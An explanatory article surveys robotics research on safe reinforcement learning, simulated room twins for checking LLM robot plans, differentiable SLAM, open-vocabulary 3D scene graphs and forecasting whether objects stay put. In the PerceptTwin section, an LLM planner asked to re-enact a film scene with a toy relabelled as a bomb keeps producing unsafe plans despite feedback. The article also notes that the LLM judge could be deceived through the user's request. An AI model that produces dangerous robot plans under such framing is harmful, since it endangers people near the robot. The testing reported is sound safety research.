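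Mani and colleagues work out the effect for a simple case where the agent draws its actions from a bell curve. With $\delta=0.005$, their formula implies that a rare bad action, three standard deviations from the average, changes the policy about 30 percent more than it otherwise would, while an equally rare good action changes it about 24 percent less. For an action one standard deviation out, the difference is only about 1 percent. At $\delta=0.0001$, the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, the effect on the rare actions shrinks to about 4 percent either way, though it may add up over many updates. Mani and colleagues call the bad actions unsafe, but the formula applies to any action that turns out worse than average, including one that earns little reward but hurts no one.

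The team added SHAPO to four existing methods and trained them in simulation, with five random seeds each. In two tasks, an agent had to reach a goal or press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards. In the other two, a four-legged and a two-legged robot had to run without falling. SHAPO improved safety, performance or both on every task. It also reduced the number of unusually unsafe episodes, which an average can hide. However, the two-legged robot still fell in at least roughly one in twenty episodes.

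The team also tested which parts of the method mattered. Limiting the change in behaviour worked better than limiting the change in parameters. Most of these methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how well the agent will do. Applying the same idea to the policy alone made the agent clearly safer, while applying it to the critic alone did not improve safety and could even raise the cost.

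The theory is looser than the results. If the agent has $n$ independent observations, a given $\delta$ corresponds to planning for the outcome at percentile

$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{2n\delta}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta=0.0001$, that is about the 33rd percentile after 1,000 observations and the 8th after 10,000. The agent therefore becomes more pessimistic as it learns, although its uncertainty should be shrinking. Mani and colleagues argue that too much caution early on would keep it from exploring. That is reasonable, but early training is also when they say the agent knows least about what is dangerous. They tried the reverse, holding the percentile fixed so that $\delta$ shrinks, and it also beat the unmodified method. Nobody knows the true $n$ in any case, because successive observations are correlated.

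I would be wrong to read these tests as evidence about real robots, since all of them ran in simulation.

The team tuned SHAPO's own settings for each task but kept the published settings for the methods it was added to, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning. Too large a $\delta$ makes training unstable. SHAPO helped little in another test with a simulated cheetah that cannot fail, as one would expect. Adding SHAPO increased training time on one task from 85 to 100 minutes.

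### Trying out a plan in a copy of the room

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) addresses the second problem, checking a plan before the robot acts on it. A large language model (LLM) can turn a request such as "prep the veggies" into a list of steps for a robot, but the steps may be impossible or dangerous. Engineers could test the steps in a simulation of the room, but building one for every room is a lot of work. PerceptTwin builds the simulation automatically from the robot's map.

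The map is a 3D scene graph, which stores objects as nodes and the relations between them as links. It is open-vocabulary, so a user can search it with free text, not just a fixed list of labels. For each object, the software either finds a similar 3D model in a large database or generates one from the robot's pictures. It places the model where the robot saw the object, keeping it upright and in proportion. An LLM then picks which of the robot's skills apply to the object, such as opening, slicing or picking up. For a scene of about 30 objects, this takes around five minutes with database models and an hour with generated ones, which look more like the real objects.

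The simulation uses fixed rules to stop any step whose conditions aren't met. For example, a one-armed robot can't open a fridge while holding a mug. A second LLM, the judge, then compares the state of the room before and after the plan and labels the result correct, incorrect or unsafe, with a reason. The planner gets this feedback and can revise the plan up to five times.

Gauthier and colleagues tried this on five tasks with blocks and vegetables, five times each, using three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 as the planner.

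| Planner | Success before feedback | Success after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

The average gain, reported as about 39 percent, is in percentage points. Gains varied widely, from 64 points for the largest model to 12 for the smallest. The hardest task, slicing two vegetables and putting them in a cooler, needs at least 17 steps. GPT-5 never completed it before receiving feedback, but succeeded in four of five runs afterward.

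The judge intervened seven times when a plan had the robot using a knife near a person. In another test, the team relabelled a plastic toy as a bomb and asked the planner to re-enact a film scene in which a robot sets one off. The planner kept producing unsafe plans even after feedback, but the judge reliably flagged them. The team checked the judge's final answers by hand and found them accurate, except that it sometimes confused "unsafe" with "incorrect" in the bomb scene. During one block task, it also wrongly judged that the tower belonged inside a box.

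These gains are large, but the comparison is only between plans before and after feedback. It doesn't separate the judge's contribution from that of the fixed rules, or show how well a planner would do with five more attempts and no simulation. The team also assumes that nobody can tamper with the judge, even though it reads the user's request, which is where someone would try to deceive it.

People benefited less clearly than the planners did. The team asked 93 participants to watch a video of either the raw map or the simulation and predict whether a plan would work. The simulation improved their accuracy by up to 18 percent on plans that broke a rule, because it could display an error message. On plans that ran to the end but might have the wrong result, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

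The success rates also apply to plans in the simulation, which contains only what the robot has mapped. If the robot's camera missed a person standing behind the cooler, the simulation would omit that person too, and nothing in it would lead the judge to flag the knife.

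## Students, collaborators and the work they did together

Krishna Murthy Jatavallabhula did his doctorate under Paull from 2018 to 2022, and he led much of the early work on the kind of map that PerceptTwin starts from. He came to Montréal with a master's degree from IIIT Hyderabad in India. NVIDIA's researcher profile, *Krishna Murthy Jatavallabhula*, lists Paull as his adviser. He is credited as Krishna Murthy on the MapLite paper, and he also worked on f-Cal. In March 2022 he went to MIT as a postdoc with Joshua Tenenbaum and Antonio Torralba, and in September 2024 he moved to FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. He was still working on robot learning there when he last updated his CV in June 2025. He and Paull kept publishing together after he left Montréal, and their two best-known papers on maps date from his time at MIT.

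### Making SLAM differentiable

A neural network learns from gradients, which the training software computes by tracing the error in the output back through every step of the calculation. This works only if each step's output changes smoothly with its input. Ordinary SLAM makes many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a camera measurement belongs to a surface already on the map or to a new one. A tiny change in the measurement doesn't affect the decision unless it crosses a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a network that processes the camera images can't learn from mistakes in the finished map.

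Krishna Murthy J., Saryazdi and colleagues (2019), in *∇SLAM*, replaced these decisions with smooth ones. (Krishna Murthy J. is Jatavallabhula, and the ∇ stands for "grad", so most people write gradSLAM.) Many SLAM systems estimate the camera's pose with the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which tries a step, checks whether the error went down, and either keeps the step or goes back. gradSLAM takes part of the step instead:

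$$x_1=x_0+\frac{\delta x}{1+e^{\,r_1-r_0}},$$

where $x_0$ is the current estimate, $\delta x$ is the proposed step, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the squared errors before and after it. If the error falls by 2, the method takes 88 percent of the step, and if it rises by 2, only 12 percent. The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would keep the bad steps and drop the good ones. That is probably just a misprint, because in most of the team's curve-fitting tests the method performed almost exactly like the original.

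The team also replaced abrupt choices in the mapping steps with gradual ones. gradSLAM spreads each measurement over several nearby map elements instead of assigning it to one, and it fades out distant measurements, which older systems cut off. To work out what a pixel should show, an ordinary system follows a ray from the camera until it hits a surface. gradSLAM averages over all the cells along the ray, giving most weight to those near the measured depth, and gets the gradient by comparing the rays of neighbouring pixels.

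Jatavallabhula and his co-authors rebuilt several existing SLAM systems this way and compared them with the originals on parts of a single living-room recording. They reported virtually no change in performance, which is true of PointFusion, whose tracking error went from 0.0071 to 0.0072. But KinectFusion's error rose by nearly a quarter, from 0.013 to 0.016, and two simpler systems improved.

This lets software trace a fault in a 3D model back to the pixels that caused it. In one demonstration, the team erased part of a depth image, built a model from the damaged sequence and compared it with a model from the intact one. The software then used the gradient to adjust the pixels and fill the hole, though fine detail was harder to recover. The test confirmed that gradients can pass from the map back to the image, but not that the system can guess missing data, since the intact images supplied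 the target. The more ambitious use, training a robot's vision on how well the robot does its job, remained future work. Others did use the code. According to Jatavallabhula's *publications*, he later connected it to a newer way of representing 3D scenes for SplaTAM, a 2024 SLAM system that Paull wasn't involved in.

### From points to objects

gradSLAM's maps had shapes and colours but no meaning. A way to add meaning came from CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers), so that a photo of a mug and the word "mug" end up with similar ones. *ConceptFusion* (2023), which Jatavallabhula conceived and led, attaches such a vector to every point of a 3D map. Paull was among the 15 co-authors, as was Florian Shkurti of the University of Toronto. A user can search the map with text, a click, a picture or a sound, and the system needs no extra training. The team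 reported that it kept track of rare concepts better than methods trained for the task, with a margin of more than 40 percent in how well the regions it found overlapped the right ones.

Storing a vector for every point takes a lot of memory, and most of it is wasted because thousands of points on the same sofa hold nearly the same vector. Another team tried ConceptFusion for *HomeRobot* (2023), a household robot project, and found that it took up to five seconds per camera frame.

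*ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) stores one vector per object. Qiao Gu in Toronto, Ali Kuwajerwala and Sacha Morin in Montréal, and Jatavallabhula at MIT shared the lead. Shkurti and Paull shared the advising equally.

Suppose a robot drives through a kitchen with a camera that records colour and depth, and a SLAM system supplies the camera's pose for each frame. A segmentation model divides each image into unlabelled regions. CLIP computes a vector for each region, and the depth readings turn the region into a small cloud of 3D points.

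The software then decides whether the region shows a new object or one it has already mapped. For each mapped object, it adds two scores between 0 and 1: the share of the region's points that lie within 2.5 centimetres of the object, and the similarity of their vectors. The region joins the object with the highest total, if that total is above 1.1. In an invented example, a second view of a kettle might score 0.5 for position and 0.9 for similarity, so it joins the kettle. A toaster touching the kettle might score 0.05 and 0.8, so it becomes a separate object. Since neither score can exceed 1, a region can't join an object on similarity alone.

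After the last frame, the software picks the ten best views of each object, and the vision-language model LLaVA describes the object in each view. LLaVA's descriptions varied between views, so GPT-4 condenses them into a single caption or rejects the object. To find relations, the software checks which objects overlap in space and keeps just enough links to connect them. Fifty objects then have at most 49 links, out of 1,225 possible pairs. GPT-4 labels each link using the two objects' captions and positions, for example as one object lying on the other.

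GPT-4 is given a request and a text list of the objects with their sizes, positions and captions, and picks the most relevant object. Ordinary navigation or grasping software then carries out the action. When a user asked for a "cuddly quacker", a Boston Dynamics Spot robot picked up a toy duck and put it in a box. When a wheeled robot in Montréal couldn't find a NASA shirt at its mapped location, the LLM sensibly suggested trying the laundry bag. Oddly, the list leaves out the links, so the relations that make the map a graph don't seem to contribute to these plans.

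Crowdworkers who checked the maps of seven scanned rooms accepted 71 percent of the captions and 88 percent of the relations. LLaVA caused most of the wrong captions. The system also missed some small or thin objects and mapped others twice, with up to five such duplicates in a scene. It labelled points more accurately than a version of ConceptFusion that used the same segmentation model (41 percent against 32, averaged across object types) but scored slightly lower on overlap (36 against 39).

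Captions helped most with indirect requests. The table shows how often CLIP, which compared vectors, and an LLM, which read the captions, returned the right object first in the scanned rooms and in REAL's lab.

| Request | Rooms, CLIP | Rooms, LLM | Lab, CLIP | Lab, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description ("a potted plant") | 59% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Use (something to hold a broken zipper) | 43% | 57% | 40% | 100% |
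| Negation (a drink other than soda) | 26% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect scores come from ten requests of each type, in a lab where the team had laid out many of the objects itself. In the scanned rooms, given a plain description and three guesses, CLIP found the object 86 percent of the time and the LLM only 64 percent, a weakness the table doesn't show. This is presumably because the LLM can't find an object that has the wrong caption.

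### A harder test

Tests of such maps usually have the system choose from a short list of labels, 88 for the scanned rooms above, so it can do well by elimination. *OpenLex3D* (Kassab, Morin and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Oxford, Freiburg and Montréal, offers between 1,000 and 3,000 labels. Four people described each object in its 23 scenes, so "couch" and "sofa" can both be right. The benchmark also sorts mistakes by type, such as naming a picture printed on a pillow instead of the pillow, confusing glasses with goggles, or mixing an object up with the clutter around it.

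ConceptGraphs with GPT captions was the best of seven versions at naming objects, but it scored only 0.43 to 0.47 out of 1, depending on the dataset. ConceptGraphs with CLIP vectors scored 0.26 to 0.41, and ConceptFusion scored 0.23 to 0.32. The scoring was lenient, because any of the first five guesses could count.

Finding objects went much worse. The systems had to outline every object that matched a query, with hundreds of queries per scene. ConceptGraphs scored an average precision between 1.5 and 5.9 out of 100, and the highest score by any system was 11.5. ConceptGraphs rose to between 11 and 22 when an outline needed only a quarter overlap with the true one, so poor outlines explain a good part of the problem. That may not matter to a robot that only has to drive up to a mug, but it matters more if the robot has to pick the mug up.

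### Whether the mug is still there

All of these maps also go out of date when people move things. Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues (2025), in *Perpetua*, address this by predicting whether an object will still be where the robot last saw it. Miguel Saavedra-Ruiz and Samer Nashed wrote the paper with Paull and Charlie Gauthier, who later led the work on PerceptTwin. Their starting point was the persistence filter, a 2016 method by Rosen, Mason and John Leonard, in whose group Paull had been a postdoc. It treats the time $T$ until an object disappears as uncertain and updates the probability that the object is still there after each observation $y$:

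$$P(T\ge t\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid T\ge t)\,P(T\ge t)}{P(y)}.$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a robot sees a mug on the counter, and mugs there stay put for an hour half the time. The camera misses a mug that is there in 10 percent of looks and reports one that isn't there equally often. An hour later the robot looks and sees no mug. The probability that it is still there falls to

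$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9}=0.1.$$

If a second look straight afterwards also finds nothing, and the two misses are independent, the probability falls to about 0.01. The original filter would now treat the mug as gone for good. Perpetua has a second filter, the "emergence" filter, for objects that come back. It switches to this filter when the probability drops below 0.05 and returns to the first when the probability that the mug is back passes 0.95.

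Perpetua can also consider several explanations at once. For example, someone may be drinking from the mug, with a 90 percent chance that it is back within an hour, or may have put it in the dishwasher, with a 10 percent chance. If both explanations seem equally likely at first and the robot sees no mug after an hour, the probability of the dishwasher explanation rises to 82 percent, and Perpetua bases its forecast on that one. In practice, it learns from earlier observations how long such absences last.

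In a simulated room where four of eight landmarks appeared and disappeared, Perpetua's average error was 0.01, compared with 0.11 for the best older method. On real pictures of a car park, its balanced accuracy was only slightly higher, at 0.823 compared with 0.813 in one view and 0.798 compared with 0.792 in the other. In the second view, methods that learn a pattern from past data without updating it after each new observation did better than Perpetua at forecasts more than ten hours ahead.

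Perpetua has that weakness because, without new observations, it just repeats a cycle, so its forecasts can't account for a weekend. Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes*, add an expected timetable, which the software learns from earlier data or gets from an LLM. The longer the robot goes without looking, the more the forecast relies on the timetable. In the navigation tests, the weight given to the last observations when choosing between the two filters halved about every four and a half minutes.

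The team then attached these forecasts to a ConceptGraphs map. The map links a mug to every place the robot has seen it, such as the cupboard, the counter and the sink, with a probability for each link. The robot tries the most likely place first. If no probability reaches 0.2, it concludes that the mug isn't there at all.

For three weeks the team followed a timetable to move 21 objects around a three-room lab every two hours during the day, then sent a robot to look for them. DualMap and HOMER are methods from other groups, and only HOMER makes predictions.

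| Method | Object in its usual place (40 searches) | Object moved (40) | Object absent (20) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGraphs | 77.5% | 0% | 50% | 41% |
| DualMap | 62.5% | 35% | 35% | 46% |
| HOMER | 45% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| New method | 70% | 65% | 75% | 69% |

This is strong evidence that a map of a lived-in place needs some kind of forecast, but the case for this particular forecast is weaker. It beat HOMER by 14 searches, of which ten involved objects that hadn't moved and only two involved objects that had. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also marked all 28 possible places by hand, because automatic detection found only some of them, and the method can't suggest a place where the robot has never seen the object. Recognition errors also lowered the success rate considerably. When the team trained the forecasts on a nearly correct timetable instead of the robot's own observations,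 success rose to 85 percent. A family would probably move its mugs less regularly than the research team, which followed a schedule.

### Other joint work

Shkurti and Paull had worked together well before ConceptFusion. In 2021 they published gradSim with Jatavallabhula, Derek Nowrouzezahrai and others. It applies the idea behind gradSLAM to physics, linking a simulator to an image renderer so that software can infer objects' physical properties from video. Jatavallabhula had helped Paull, Nowrouzezahrai and James Forbes write a 2020 grant proposal on closely related methods. Shkurti and Paull also worked on Taskography, published in 2021, which the Robotics and Embodied AI Lab describes as the first large benchmark for planning robot tasks over 3D scene graphs. Taskography left out vision and gave the planners finished graphs. Two years later, ConceptGraphs offered an open-vocabulary way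 to build such graphs.

Paull worked on the Gigapixel driving simulator with Christopher Pal, another Mila professor. Learning directly from images by trial and error would have taken far too much data, so the team first trained a "teacher" that had access to information the cameras don't provide. The image-based software then learned to imitate the teacher while doing the driving itself. Results kept improving as the team added more of this practice.

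Paull also shares some of his supervision in Montréal. He co-supervised Raj Ghugare, a software developer in Glen Berseth's group who worked on reinforcement learning. Nashed worked with Mostafa Elaraby and Paull on how networks that keep learning new tasks get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They found that this decline is only weakly related to how much a network forgets earlier tasks, and that they could reverse part of the decline by recalibrating the network's scores without retraining.

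Saavedra-Ruiz and Paull also helped develop FlowMaps, which predicts objects' future positions in continuous space and can apply what it learns in one home to another. It beat other methods in its own tests, which covered more than 600 searches. In the simulations for the 2026 scene-graph paper, however, FlowMaps succeeded in 57.5 percent of searches, while the newer method succeeded in 71.6 percent and needs much less data.

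Luca Carlone of MIT, a co-author of the 2017 Duckietown paper, more recently worked with Paull on the survey *3D Scene Graphs: Open Challenges and Future Directions*. Martin Büchner and Abhinav Valada from the OpenLex3D team are also co-authors. Research groups have defined scene graphs differently and used different methods to build and test the maps, which makes their results hard to compare, so the survey proposes a common definition.
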